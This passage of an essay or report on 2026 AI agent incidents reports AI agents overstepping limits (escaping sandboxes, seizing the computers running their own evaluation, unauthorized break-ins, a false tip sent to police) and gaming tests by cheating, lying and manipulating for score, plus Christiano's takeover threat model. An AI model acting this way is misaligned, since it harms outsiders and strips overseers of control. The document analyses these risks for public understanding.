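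Some security specialists resented being left out. In September the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton briefed US senators on the dangers of AI with Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators. In *Secure What Is Already Here*, Lee (2026) complained that nobody in the room represented cybersecurity or the people who investigate break-ins. Hinton had recently said that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. Lee doubted that people believed such numbers, because nobody was cashing in their retirement savings. This argument is weak, because someone who accepts Hinton's figure still has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the decade and may need those savings. Lee's complaint about who attended is stronger, because the recent evidence of danger had come from break-ins.

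Zack Korman, who founded a security company, went further in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate with Liron Shapira, who considers human extinction a serious possibility. Korman argued that bad things can happen without ending humanity, and that each one gives people a chance to respond. He had also written that the focus on extinction would get people killed. Shapira doubted that anyone at the AI companies had a big red button to press when the time came. OpenAI's Control Room is similar to such a button, but it works only on systems that the company still controls.

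James Mickens, a computer security scholar at Harvard, does not clearly belong to either side. He told the Harvard Gazette in August that AI companies could not guarantee aligned behaviour in every situation and that the risks were no longer theoretical. His research group had published work on making sandboxes harder to escape the year before, when some people still dismissed the danger as science fiction.

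Mickens also described a sizable minority of security researchers who distrusted the companies' announcements. Some suspected that models had escaped before and that the companies were now publicizing escapes to prepare for a claim to have built AGI. Mickens thought OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts were plausible, but said the public could not check them. Wijk and colleagues later partly addressed this doubt by reading OpenAI's transcripts, though only for one incident and on terms they had agreed with OpenAI in advance.

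In mid-October NIST and two other US agencies published guidance on preparing for such incidents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security executive objected that the guidance was mainly for organizations that train or test agents, not for those the agents break into. He wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorized actions since July, and that about half of them had affected an outsider. Including other documented cases, he put the number at probably more than 80. In one case an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody noticed for 72 days.

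The executive's company sells security services, so it would benefit if potential victims spent more on defence, but the long delays support his point. He also noted that the guidance excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because it treats the agent as following instructions. A company whose files were stolen would have to find out why the agent took them before knowing whether the guidance applied.

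### Christiano's comparison with a takeover

In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave three public lectures on the risk that AI systems will take control from humans. Since writing about worst-case reliability, he had headed safety at the US government's main AI testing agency and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he gave the lectures only on his own behalf. He thought the risk of a takeover within three years was high. He put the chance at about one in two if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He acknowledged that no model or set of past cases could justify a number, so the estimate is a personal judgement.

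In his introduction to the text he published with Christiano, the podcast host Rob Wiblin sums up the comparison with Hugging Face. Wiblin says the agents took over the group of computers running their own evaluation, and that the attack developed almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

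The findings of METR and Redwood fit this description. The agents cooperated without permission, divided up the work and gained access to one system after another. But they were trying to pass a test, and their interest in Hugging Face declined when they found little there about the scorer. Agents seeking power for its own sake would have had good reason to keep their access. The attack is therefore stronger evidence that agents can organize themselves than that they want power over people.

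Christiano expected the models' aims to grow because of how they are trained. He argued that current methods produce models that seek high scores, and that models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A model that expects people to take away its score has a motive to stop them, which would supply the first of the missing elements. The incidents of 2026 do not show that a model with this motive would go on to seek complete control.

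Christiano and Korman both thought that people could respond to early failures, and Christiano had made a similar point against Yudkowsky in 2022. Korman expected plenty of opportunities to respond, but Christiano feared that an out-of-control group of AI systems might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He thought developers should probably slow down immediately and use the time to build the security and institutions they would need to stop later.
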